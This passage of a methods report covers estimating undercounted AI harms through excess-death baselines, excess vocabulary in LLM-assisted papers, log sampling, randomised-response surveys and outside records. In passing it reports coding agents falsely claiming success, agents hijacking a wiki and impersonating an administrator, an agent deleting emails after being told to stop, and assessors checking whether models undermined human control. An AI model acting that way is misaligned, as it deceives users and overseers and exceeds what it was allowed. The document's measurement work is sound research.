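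Suppose a country reports 98, 101, 100, 99, 102, 100 and 100 deaths over a week. One way to test these numbers is to divide the sum of their squared distances from the mean by the mean. The sum is 10 and the mean is 100, so the ratio is 0.1. For seven days of Poisson counts, this ratio would average 6, and the chance of getting 0.1 or less is about 1 in 50,000.

In an early version of the analysis, the test flagged 21 countries in the WHO's data. Excess mortality figures suggest that most of them were greatly undercounting COVID-19 deaths.

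A suspicious series can have an innocent cause. If a laboratory can process only 100 tests a day during a large outbreak, the daily number of confirmed cases may stay close to the number of positives expected in 100 tests. The test also misses some kinds of undercounting. If a country records a random tenth of its deaths, and the true counts follow a Poisson distribution, the recorded counts will too, so they will look natural even though they are 90% too low.

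For AI, the test would suit a long series of large counts, such as the number of complaints about an AI system that a company reports each week. A company that reported almost exactly 200 every week would need to explain why, though the reason might be that its complaints team can handle only 200. Public incident databases are less suitable because their counts are small. The AIID, for example, has six individual self-harm cases for 2025, which is far too few for the test.

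### Undisclosed AI use in scientific papers

Kobak also helped to adapt the excess-deaths method to AI. Many scientists use large language models (LLMs) to write or edit their papers without saying so. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured how often each word appeared in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. They extended the trend from 2021 and 2022 to predict each word's frequency in 2024, then subtracted the prediction from the actual frequency.

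The word "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing the more common word "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, so LLMs had probably altered at least 5.2% of abstracts. The researchers then counted abstracts that contained at least one word from a larger set. The excess was 13.6 percentage points for a set of 291 rare words and 13.4 points for a separate set of ten common words. They concluded that LLMs had processed at least 13.5% of abstracts in 2024, or more than 200,000 papers a year.

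Earlier years served as a placebo test. From 2013 to 2019, no word exceeded its expected frequency by even one percentage point. Some did during the pandemic, but almost all were subject-matter words, such as "lockdown". The words that did so in 2024 were mostly stylistic.

Later work by the same group shows that the 13.5% figure greatly underestimated total use. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, examined the full text of about 1.2 million open-access papers. They estimated that 31% of abstracts and 52% of full papers had signs of LLM use in 2024, rising to 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers by December 2025. The percentages are higher for full papers partly because LLM use in any section counts.

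The earlier figure was too low because some LLM-assisted abstracts contain none of the chosen words, and some human authors use them anyway. Let β be the share of papers written with an LLM's help, *p* the share of human-written papers that contain a given word, and *L* the share of LLM-assisted papers that contain it. The share of all papers that contain the word is then:

*q* = (1 − β)*p* + β*L*

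The excess, *q* − *p*, is therefore β(*L* − *p*), which is always less than β if *p* is above zero or *L* is below one. Nobody knows *L*, but it can't be more than 1, so:

β ≥ (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, compared with an expected 33%. The simple excess is 17 percentage points, but the formula implies that at least 0.17 / 0.67, or 25%, of abstracts were LLM-assisted. The researchers applied the formula to sets of words large enough that nearly every LLM-assisted paper should contain at least one, which should put *L* close to 1 and the lower bound close to the true share. In simulations, their estimates came within two percentage points of the true share.

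The main uncertainty is again the baseline, which assumes that trends in human writing from 2018 to 2022 would have continued to 2025. People may have picked up words from LLMs in their own writing, or avoided words that make them look like LLM users. If human authors had come to use "these" in 38% of abstracts instead of 33%, the lower bound would fall from 25% to 19%. Holzwarth and colleagues expect such changes to be smaller and slower than the effect of LLMs themselves. Surveys offer some support for their estimates. Over 70% of respondents to a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley said they used LLMs for help with writing, compared with the researchers' estimate of 77% of full papers for that year.

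These studies measure hidden use, not hidden harm. A scientist who asks an LLM to correct the grammar in a paper hasn't harmed anyone. In the recorded-incidents identity, the result is an estimate of exposure. Estimating harm would also require knowing how often a specific problem, such as invented citations, occurs in papers written with LLM help and in papers written without it.

### How many deaths a national total can hide

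Excess vocabulary is easy to detect because LLMs changed a large share of all papers within about two years. Most AI harms probably make up a much smaller share of the totals that include them. Suicide is an important example because several families have blamed chatbots for a death.

The United States records about 49,000 suicides a year. If these deaths are independent of one another, the standard deviation of the annual number is √49,000, or about 220. Researchers would normally want a rise of about twice that, or 430, before concluding that it was more than chance. If chatbots caused 300 additional deaths in a year, the total would rise to about 49,300, which is too small an increase to distinguish from ordinary variation.

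Even the 430 assumes that the researcher knows the baseline exactly. A 1% error in the baseline shifts the estimate by 490 deaths in either direction. If the year's total matched the baseline exactly, the true rise could still be as large as 430 + 490, or about 900 deaths.

More years of data reduce the effect of chance but not errors in the baseline. Over five years, 300 additional deaths a year add up to 1,500, three times the standard deviation of about 495. But a 1% error in the baseline over the same period comes to 2,450 deaths, more than the 1,500 additional deaths.

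A researcher is more likely to detect the harm in a smaller group where it is concentrated. The next table shows the smallest rise that could be distinguished from chance variation if the baseline were known exactly.

| Usual deaths per year | Standard deviation | Smallest rise that stands out | As a share of the usual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,000 | 221 | 434 | 0.9% |
| 5,000 | 71 | 139 | 2.8% |
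| 500 | 22 | 44 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 20% |

If most of the 300 deaths were in a group that usually has 5,000 deaths, they would probably be noticeable. The researcher has to choose the group beforehand, for instance because its members use chatbots much more than others do. Someone who checks 20 groups and reports whichever has the biggest rise will often report a rise that is due to chance.

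A small rise in suicides can stand out when the total is small, as it did in Puerto Rico. Cowan and colleagues found 142 suicides there in the six months after Hurricane Maria, up from 104 in the same period a year earlier. The risk was 41% higher, with an interval of 9% to 82%. The same increase of 38 deaths would be about a sixth of one standard deviation in the US total.

That rise may partly reflect how officials classified deaths. Over the same period, deaths of undetermined type fell from 1,087 to 905. If officials recorded as suicides just a few dozen deaths that they would have called undetermined the year before, that would account for the whole increase. Counts of deaths from a particular cause are easier to analyse than counts of all deaths, but they depend on someone's judgement of the cause.

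### When the method could work for AI

The method needs a register that covers every case of some outcome, whether or not AI played a part, and the people who keep it should have no stake in hiding AI's role. Deaths, hospital admissions, bankruptcies and road crashes are all recorded this way to some degree, though minor crashes often go unreported. Many AI harms have no such register. A bank may log every loan it refuses, but nobody keeps a register of unjustified refusals. Nor does anyone record every time a chatbot gives bad advice, so the method can't be used to check researchers' estimates of millions of troubling conversations.

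A stable baseline is harder to find for AI than for Hurricane Maria, which arrived on a known date, because people have taken up AI gradually. If a harm grows gradually, a researcher can mistake it for part of the ordinary trend. Suppose an AI system causes 100 deaths in its first year, 200 in its second and 300 in its third. A trend line fitted to total deaths in those three years would include 400 deaths from the system in its prediction for the fourth, so if the system causes 400 deaths that year, none of them will count as excess.

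Kobak and colleagues avoided this mistake by leaving 2023 out of their baseline, since LLMs might already have affected papers that year. A researcher studying a hospital's diagnostic system would likewise need a baseline from before the hospital adopted it.

A comparison group helps to separate the effects of AI from other changes that happened at the same time. In an invented example, a group of hospitals adopts an AI system, and serious complications rise from 10,000 a year to 11,500. In a similar group without the system, they rise from 10,000 to 10,600. This suggests that complications in the first group would have risen by 6% without the system, so the expected number is 10,600 and the excess is 900, not 1,500. Without a comparison group, people can easily blame a system for too much harm. Some people who received debt notices from Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme,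 later died, but estimating the excess deaths would require knowing how many would have died anyway.

The comparison group must not use the AI system either. If doctors in the second group of hospitals consulted a chatbot on their phones, and this also caused complications, the estimate of 900 would leave out part of the harm from AI. Hospitals that choose to adopt a system may also differ from the rest. They may be larger, or take sicker patients, whose numbers are growing faster. Introducing the system in stages, with the order of hospitals chosen at random, would deal with this problem better than any statistical adjustment.

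The effect must also be large enough to detect, as in the suicide example. An AI harm spread thinly over a whole country could cause many deaths without producing a visible excess. But if deaths don't rise above a well-built baseline, that still limits how large the net effect could be. With the figures above, a suicide total that exactly matched its baseline would make a net rise of several thousand deaths a year implausible, though it couldn't rule out several hundred.

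### When benefits hide harm

An excess measures harm minus any benefit. Suppose an AI system that helps emergency departments decide which patients to treat first prevents 500 deaths a year and causes 300. The register will show 200 fewer deaths than expected. The system saves lives overall, but the 300 deaths are still AI incidents, and they may be mostly among one group of patients whose symptoms the system tends to misread.

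The pandemic had a similar effect on death registers. Several countries recorded fewer deaths than expected in some months of 2020 and 2021, partly because influenza was less severe. Msemburi and colleagues therefore suggest that a well-measured excess may be a reliable lower bound on deaths from COVID-19. The same reasoning can apply to AI if it prevents more deaths than other causes add. Where other causes raise the number of deaths, the excess could just as easily overstate the deaths AI caused.

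Researchers can find some of the hidden harm by dividing the total into categories. In the emergency department example, deaths might rise among patients with one condition and fall among all the others. In Puerto Rico, deaths from cardiovascular disease rose by 367 after the hurricane compared with the year before, while cancer deaths fell by 126. The total alone would not show these opposite changes.

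Dividing the total into smaller counts makes each count more subject to chance. Counts by cause of death also depend on the doctors who fill out the death certificates, some of whom may prefer not to name the cause. Dividing by age, place or hospital avoids this problem because those facts are harder to dispute. But if an AI system saves one patient and kills another of the same age in the same hospital, the count doesn't change.

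## Sampling records and scaling up: audits, log reviews and confidential surveys

Many AI harms don't appear in any public register, but AI companies usually keep records of what their systems do, such as logs of conversations. A random sample of those records can set an upper limit on the number of incidents, which a list of reported cases can't do because it contains only the incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A random sample also includes ordinary activity, and an unreported incident is as likely to be in it as one that made the news.

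### The rule of three

Suppose a company has a billion records, and reviewers read a random 10,000 of them without finding an incident. If a share *p* of all records contain an incident, the chance that *n* random records contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

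*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean records the limit is 0.03%, or 300,000 in a billion. The company may have had no incidents, but the sample can't rule out that many.

This ceiling on the total assumes that the reviewers recognise every incident they read. If they recognise only a share *s*, the ceiling becomes 3 × (all records) / (*n* × *s*). If they recognise half, for example, it doubles to 600,000 incidents.

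When the sample contains incidents, it also gives a lower bound on the total number. The next table assumes a random sample of 10,000 records out of a billion, and reviewers who make no mistakes.

| Incidents found | Best estimate of the total | 95% floor | 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 474,000 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 82,000 | 775,000 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 543,000 | 1,696,000 |

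Sampling works much better for common harms than for rare ones. To bring the ceiling down to 1,000, reviewers would have to read 3 million records without finding a case. If 100 of the billion conversations had ended in a death, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including any of them.

### Why the company can't choose the sample

The rule of three requires every record to have the same chance of selection. Suppose that a million of the billion records contain an incident. A random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten of them, and the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 22,000. But if the company hands over 10,000 records that it has already checked and found free of incidents, the reviewers will find none either, and their result will apply only to those 10,000 records.

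Small exclusions can also raise the ceiling sharply. If the company lets reviewers draw a random sample from 99% of its records, the other 1% is 10 million records, and all of them could contain incidents. The ceiling after a clean sample is then 10 million plus 297,000, about 34 times what it would be with no exclusions.

A company can give an outside reviewer incomplete records without meaning to hide anything. It may have agreed not to keep some business customers' conversations, or it may offer the logs that are easiest to export. So the reviewer needs a complete index of the records, checked against a source such as billing data, and should draw the random sample only after the company has finalized the index.

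Reviews of whatever logs are available can still be informative. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent said it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one that it couldn't convert. With this many sessions, the error from chance is only about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. But the sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce, the nonprofit laboratory that published the study, and people elsewhere may use coding agents quite differently, so multiplying the 2% by the number of coding sessions worldwide would give an unreliable total. Many false reports of success may also do no harm because the user notices them.

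### What random audits miss

Tax agencies have used random audits for decades. Most tax audits target suspicious returns, so the share of cheats among the people audited is much higher than among all taxpayers. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) therefore also audits a random sample of returns. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), by the economist Henrik Kleven and colleagues, analysed a large audit experiment in Denmark. It found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had also reported to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer had reported.

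Even thorough examiners miss some hidden income. The IRS concluded from its 1976 audits that the true amount of certain kinds of unreported income was 3.28 times what its examiners had found without third-party documents. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (2021), by John Guyton and colleagues, found that random audits mostly fail to detect sophisticated evasion by the very rich, such as hiding income in offshore accounts, which means *s* was close to zero in those cases.

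The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a way to study missed violations, called detection-controlled estimation. It treats each audit result as a product of two chances:

share found = share with a violation × share of violations that the examiner detects

Suppose two examiners each receive 1,000 randomly assigned tax returns. The first finds unreported income in 200 and the second in 100. Both sets should contain about the same number of violations, so the second examiner has probably missed at least 100, unless the first reported violations that weren't there. The comparison doesn't show how many the first examiner missed. If the first examiner catches everything, 20% of returns have a violation, but if that examiner catches only half, 40% do. To estimate the true rate, the researcher needs a further assumption, such as that the best examiners catch everything or that detection follows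 a particular mathematical form.

The same design would work for AI logs, with transcripts assigned at random to different reviewers. Researchers could also mix in transcripts known to contain an incident and see how many the reviewers catch. This gives an estimate of *s* if the planted cases are as hard to recognise as the real ones.

*Counting the Uncounted* (Rafe and Das, 2026) set out to count the road crashes in Texas that involved a pregnant person, and used a random audit to check its automated search of police records. The state's crash database has no field for pregnancy, but police officers write a short account of each crash. A keyword search flagged 6,840 of 5,018,079 accounts, and a language model confirmed 5,333 of those. To find cases the keywords had missed, the researchers ran the same model on a random sample of 499,306 unflagged accounts, about one in ten. Reviewers who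 could not see the model's answers then checked every account in that sample that it had marked as positive or borderline.

The final estimate was 5,467 crashes (95% interval 5,306 to 5,577), only 2.5% more than the number confirmed using the model. If the sample of unflagged accounts had contained no missed cases, the rule of three would have given an upper limit of about 30 missed cases.

The human checks mattered because pregnancies are rare in these accounts. If a model wrongly flagged one account in 1,000, it would produce about 5,000 false cases across the state, nearly as many as the real ones. An AI company that used a model to search a billion conversations for a rare harm would have the same problem on a larger scale.

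However, the audit measured only what officers had written down. Rafe and Das used birth statistics to calculate the expected number of pregnant drivers in the crashes, and the officers' accounts mentioned at most 3.09% of that number in any year. Officers were far more likely to mention a pregnancy when the driver was injured. An audit of AI logs has the same limit, because a log can record what a chatbot told a user but may not record what the user did next.

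### Rate times exposure: the self-harm estimates

Outsiders who can't sample a company's logs can sometimes multiply a published rate by an estimate of exposure. Mengesha and colleagues reached their totals of 2.4 million bad conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025 this way. They started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, took the 18% who were in the United States, and divided by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic to include other chatbots. They then multiplied each week's users by OpenAI's figure of 0.15%.

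They assumed that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The last row of this table follows from their figures.

| | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million | 850 million |
| Weekly US users of all chatbots | 34 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations per week (0.15% of those users) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
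| Assumed share with a bad response | 60% | 8% |
| Conversations per week with a bad response | 31,000 | 29,000 |

The annual totals suggest a steady increase, but the monthly figures rise and then fall. If the number of users grew evenly during 2025, bad conversations reached about 150,000 a week in July, then fell by four-fifths by December. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a reversal within a year. They classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that use grew while harm per use fell. In simulations that allowed for uncertainty in the four annual totals, the trend fit that label 59% of the time, harm per use rose 10% of the time, and the trends were too small to classify 32% of the time.

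The estimates count conversations. They don't show how many of these people later hurt themselves or died, or whether the chatbot's response made a difference.

The assumption about bad responses is probably the weakest, because it comes from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, and some of the results appeared only as charts or relative changes. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often, the estimate for 2024 would fall from 2.4 million to 240,000. The tests also counted a response as "bad" if it fell short of OpenAI's standards, which could be a milder failure than encouraging suicide. However, some models' safeguards weaken over long conversations, and several of the suicides that led to lawsuits followed thousands of messages.

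The 0.15% figure could be too low or too high. It covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, so it leaves out many people who talk about self-harm or less specific suicidal thoughts. But false alarms could make up much of such a small percentage. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, the true share would be about 0.05%, and the 2024 estimate would fall to 800,000. OpenAI published the figure in October 2025, but Mengesha and colleagues applied it to both years, and people may have become more willing to confide in chatbots over that time.

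A percentage of users also differs from a percentage of conversations. Someone who has five relevant conversations in a week counts once, and someone whose one long conversation continues into a second week counts once in each week.

Applying ChatGPT's rates to other chatbots matters less. ChatGPT had at least 60% of the traffic throughout, so the total would fall by at most 40% if other chatbots had no bad conversations, and rise by at most 40% if their rate were twice as high as ChatGPT's. Higher rates are plausible on platforms such as Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, because these platforms are popular with teenagers and the characters tend to agree with users. The estimate also double-counts people who use two chatbots.

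If the two most important figures were both as low as in these examples, the 2024 estimate would be 80,000 conversations, 30 times lower than the published 2.4 million. That is still 40,000 times the two matches in the AIID for that year, so the claim that incident databases miss almost all such conversations is much safer than the published estimate. If reviewers could read a random sample of 1,000 conversations that OpenAI's system had flagged, they could replace the 60% with a direct estimate. Its margin of sampling error would be about three percentage points, and reviewers' errors of judgement could add to that.

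### What outside assessors could see by late 2026

Until the autumn of 2026, most outside reviewers worked from what companies gave them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, but it made no redactions.

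On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its results. The team has six members, and Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

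An assessor with this kind of access could in principle draw its own random sample of internal records. The company might redact the examples but leave the estimated rate of harm. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. But that review dealt with catastrophic risk, and estimating everyday harm to users would be a different project.

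OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but the company's pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in November.

METR's project comes closest to a random audit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR can sample transcripts and monitoring records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR sets its own priorities within that run. If it draws its own sample from a complete index, it could estimate how often the model misbehaved during that run. It could not extend the estimate to other training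 runs or to the public's use of ChatGPT.

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). One of their questions is whether models have tried to undermine human control during internal use. If they find no attempts in a random sample, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the number of attempts, but would not show that none occurred. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but may not request them simply because a finding is unfavourable.

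Transluce's pilot at OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff can review selected evaluations and "a large number of transcripts" from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything more. Transluce can't use the transcripts to set a ceiling unless it can draw them at random. It also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. The model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was used only internally, so Transluce's public report would not include a similar discovery.

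Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help the company's own researchers. All four projects focus on training and internal use, so none is likely to show how often the public is harmed. OpenAI was separately searching its past records for incidents, but that search is not an independent random sample.

### Asking insiders who fear reprisal

Employees may know about incidents that don't appear in any log an outsider can see. If a survey asks them directly, some will deny knowing about any for fear of losing their jobs. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a solution called randomised response, which uses chance to hide what each person's answer means.

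Suppose that a researcher asks 1,000 employees whether they know of an AI incident that their employer has kept quiet. Before answering, each employee privately rolls a die. Anyone who rolls a one says yes, anyone who rolls a six says no, and everyone else answers truthfully. If π is the share who know of an incident, then:

share who say yes = 1/6 + (4/6) × π

If 300 people say yes, 0.30 = 0.167 + 0.667π, so π is 0.20. About 200 of the employees know of a hidden incident, but the researcher can't tell which ones. Many of the yes answers come only from the die, so someone who said yes has a 56% chance of knowing about an incident.

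This privacy makes the estimate less precise. The 95% interval runs from about 16% to 24%. The researcher would need only a third as many people to get the same precision from a direct question, if they all answered honestly.

The method also relies on people following the instructions. Some who roll a one may refuse to say yes because it feels like a confession. If a tenth of the employees always said no, about 270 would say yes instead of 300, and the estimate would fall from 20% to about 15%. People who say yes because they misunderstand the rules raise the estimate, and this error matters most when the true share is small.

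Tests of randomised response against known answers have had mixed results. When Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016) asked people how they had voted in a Mississippi referendum on abortion, randomised response came much closer to the official result than a direct question did. But when Wolter and Preisendörfer (2013) surveyed people convicted of minor offences, only about 60% admitted to a conviction, whether asked directly or through randomised response.

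A list experiment is easier to explain to respondents. The researcher gives half of them a list of three harmless statements, such as "I have changed teams this year", and asks only how many are true. The other half see the same list plus the sensitive statement, that they know of a hidden incident. If the two groups average 1.4 and 1.6 true statements, about 20% of respondents know of one.

With 500 people in each group and a typical spread of answers, the 95% interval would run from about 9% to 31%, so a list experiment needs a large sample. It also fails to protect someone for whom all four statements are true, since an answer of four reveals that they all are. The researcher can reduce this risk by choosing statements that are rarely all true of the same person. The longer list may also change how people respond to the harmless statements, which would bias the difference.

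The network scale-up method asks people about their acquaintances. Researchers developed it after the 1985 earthquake in Mexico City, when the number of deaths was in dispute. Suppose that an industry has 50,000 workers and that 500 of them answer a survey. They know 60 colleagues each on average, or 30,000 in total, and report that 90 of these colleagues have dealt with a hidden incident. The estimate for the whole industry is:

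50,000 × 90 / 30,000 = 150 people

Respondents don't have to say anything about themselves, but they may not know what their colleagues have seen. If only one in three people who dealt with a hidden incident told their acquaintances, the true number would be 450. Confidentiality agreements could make that share even smaller. Security staff may also know mostly other security staff, so a survey that reaches few of them will miss most of the people who deal with incidents. Respondents are bad at estimating how many people they know, and if they overstate that number, the estimate will be too low.

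All three methods count people, so estimating the number of incidents takes another step. The 200 employees in the randomised response example might all know of the same incident, or each know of a different one. If 20 employees know of each incident on average, and nobody knows of more than one, the 200 employees represent ten incidents. A researcher could ask respondents how many colleagues know about the incident, though they may not be able to tell. None of these surveys can detect an incident that no employee has noticed.

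## Which outside records could bound the undercount, and how to combine them

Audits and staff surveys need some access to the company. But insurers, courts, hospitals and users also hold records of AI harm, and a company can't easily suppress all of them. Some of these records can provide a lower or upper bound on the number of incidents, while others can only show whether it is rising or falling.

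| Record | Who holds it | Does the holder gain from silence? | Harm it covers | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims | Insurers | Sometimes, because private claims data help an insurer compete | Insured losses and lawsuits against policyholders | Floor, if insurers label AI claims |
| Court filings | Courts | No, though private settlements keep cases out | Harm that someone can trace and afford to sue over | Floor for proven cases, trend for filings |
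| Hospital and poison-centre data | Hospitals and health agencies | Rarely, unless the hospital's own AI system is at fault | Injuries, overdoses and self-harm | Floor if staff ask about AI, very loose ceiling from all cases |
| Consumer complaints | Consumer agencies and companies | Agencies no, companies yes | Harm that users notice, such as a wrong charge | Floor for verified cases, trend |
| Victims' security logs | Organisations whose systems AI agents entered or misused | Often, to protect their reputation | Break-ins, spam and data theft | Floor |
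| Public transcripts | Users and social media platforms | Users no, but their employers may | Misbehaviour visible in a chat or coding session | Floor for verified harm, trend |
| Whistleblower reports | Regulators, lawyers and journalists | No, but the employer does | Incidents that an organisation conceals | Floor for verified cases |
| Platform takedowns | Platforms and AI companies | Mixed, since a high number can suggest diligence or a serious problem | Content and accounts that the platform detects | Trend, if detection stays the same |

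A list of known cases can only raise the lower bound on the number of harms. Without a random sample, setting an upper bound requires a complete count of some wider category that includes those harms. For example, if a country's hospitals treated 5,000 people for deliberate overdoses, chatbots can't have contributed to more than 5,000 of those cases, but that limit is far too high to be useful.

Insurance claims look promising because a policyholder has to report a loss to get paid. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) explains that most of the risk from AI agents currently falls under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. An insurer can therefore pay for an AI failure without recording it as one. The paper recommends that insurers build a shared incident database. Vehicle insurance claims are already more useful, since insurers pay for crashes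 whether a person or software was driving.

Victims' logs can reveal an incident that the AI company has not disclosed. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, the wiki's public edit history recorded what they did. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, reports that the agents at one point posed as an administrator by using a nearly identical username with one Cyrillic letter, and that OpenAI seems to have known about the takeover for months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, cites visits to the wiki from OpenAI's internet addresses, just before the activity stopped, as evidence that the company knew. Other traces are harder to attribute. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page, which collects signs of AI agents on the public internet, includes a case from October 2026 in which the model and its operator are unknown.

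### A search of public posts

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched the social media platform X for evidence of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its users or developers did not intend. It also counted related behaviour that was covert or unintended but not both. In one case, an agent kept deleting a user's emails after the user repeatedly told it to stop.

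The researchers collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026. Each post mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or shock, and included an image or a link to a chat. An inexpensive language model discarded about 95% of them, which left 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

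The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a minimum score of 6 would have left 182. The researchers tested the model on 52 posts and found that it agreed with two human reviewers about as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. But the researchers had picked those posts to include clear examples, so the test doesn't show how many of the 895 were false alarms. If the model had wrongly accepted one in 1,000 of the posts it scored, about 183 of the 895 would be false alarms.

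The 698 is also not a floor for AI incidents as defined here, because the scoring did not require harm. Most of the harm that did occur was minor or easy to reverse, with exceptions such as a coding agent that deleted a live system holding two and a half years of student work. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some screenshots may be fake and that some agents may simply have misunderstood their instructions. A researcher who contacted the users and confirmed the harm in, say, 50 cases would have a floor of 50.

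Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so a general increase in posting about the subject doesn't explain most of the growth. But companies released several new coding agents during those months. If use of agents roughly tripled, that could account for the rest without any change in how often an agent misbehaves. The researchers had no data on use and say they can't separate these explanations.

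The three researchers, who work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, expect the true number to be much higher, since many developers can't share transcripts from work and many users don't recognise the behaviour or don't post about it. The Centre now runs a continuing version of the search, which had recorded more than 1,600 incidents in 2026, mostly from software developers, according to Eastern Eye (2026). The search is much less likely to pick up harm to people who don't write software or don't use X.

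Company records may contain far more cases than public posts do. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September 2026 Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour. Comparing that figure with the number of public posts would not give a reporting probability, because an episode may be much less serious than an incident and may have happened inside the company.

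### An index of incidents per use

Trout and colleagues wanted an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject. The team combined four sets of figures into an incident index: AIID cases, OpenAI's disclosures, Anthropic's disclosures, and lawsuits. The companies' disclosures include banned accounts, content moderation and reports of suspected child abuse material. A second index tracks use, including the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users and business spending on AI models.

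Both indices start at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen to 3.77 / 19.26, or about 20% of the 2023 level. Leaving out any one set of figures gave results between 11% and 31%.

The paper's appendix lists many reasons for caution:

- **Press attention.** More interest in AI leads to more entries in the AIID, but individual failures may get less coverage as they become routine. The authors suspect that the growth in underreporting outweighs the extra attention.
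- **Detection.** A company that spends more on finding misuse will report more of it. Its figures also include harm that it prevented.
- **Lawsuits.** Filings depend on lawyers and legal theories as well as on harm, and an allegation may be false.
- **Missing data.** There are only three annual figures, and several sets have none for 2023.

A single policy decision can also distort a count of takedowns. When OpenAI dropped a feature that let search engines find shared chats, it removed the links in bulk. Those removals made up over 80% of the company's own-initiative moderation actions in 2024, so the paper excludes them.

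Better detection can raise the number of reported harms while actual harm falls. Suppose users post 1,000 harmful AI-generated videos in one year and the platform finds 20% of them, so it reports 200. The next year they post 600 and the platform finds 60%, so it reports 360. Reports rise by 80% although the number of harmful videos falls by 40%. Trout and colleagues suspect a similar effect at OpenAI, where moderation actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while daily messages grew 5.8-fold.

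This bias would make the paper's conclusion too cautious, because harm per use would have fallen even faster than the index suggests. Underreporting could bias the conclusion the other way. If harm per use had stayed the same since 2023, incidents would have grown 19-fold, and the index would show the same fall if the reporting probability had dropped, for example, from 10% to 2%. A drop that large in two years seems unlikely for lawsuits over deaths but quite possible for minor chatbot errors. The index is therefore moderate evidence that frontier AI became safer per use. It does not measure the size of the undercount, and the paper did not try to estimate an absolute rate.

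### Adding assumptions one at a time

The economist Charles Manski helped develop partial identification, a way to find the range of answers that fit the data under stated assumptions. Researchers begin with assumptions that almost everyone accepts and report the range, however wide. They then add stronger assumptions and show how much each one narrows the range. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) restates his "Law of Decreasing Credibility", under which conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger.

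Manski and Molinari (2020) used the method in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. By April 6, 2020, only about 0.5% of people in Illinois had been tested, and about 0.1% of the population had tested positive. Positive results were very reliable, so at least 0.1% had been infected. The untested 99.5% could in principle all have been infected or all have escaped infection, so the data alone put almost no upper limit on the infection rate.

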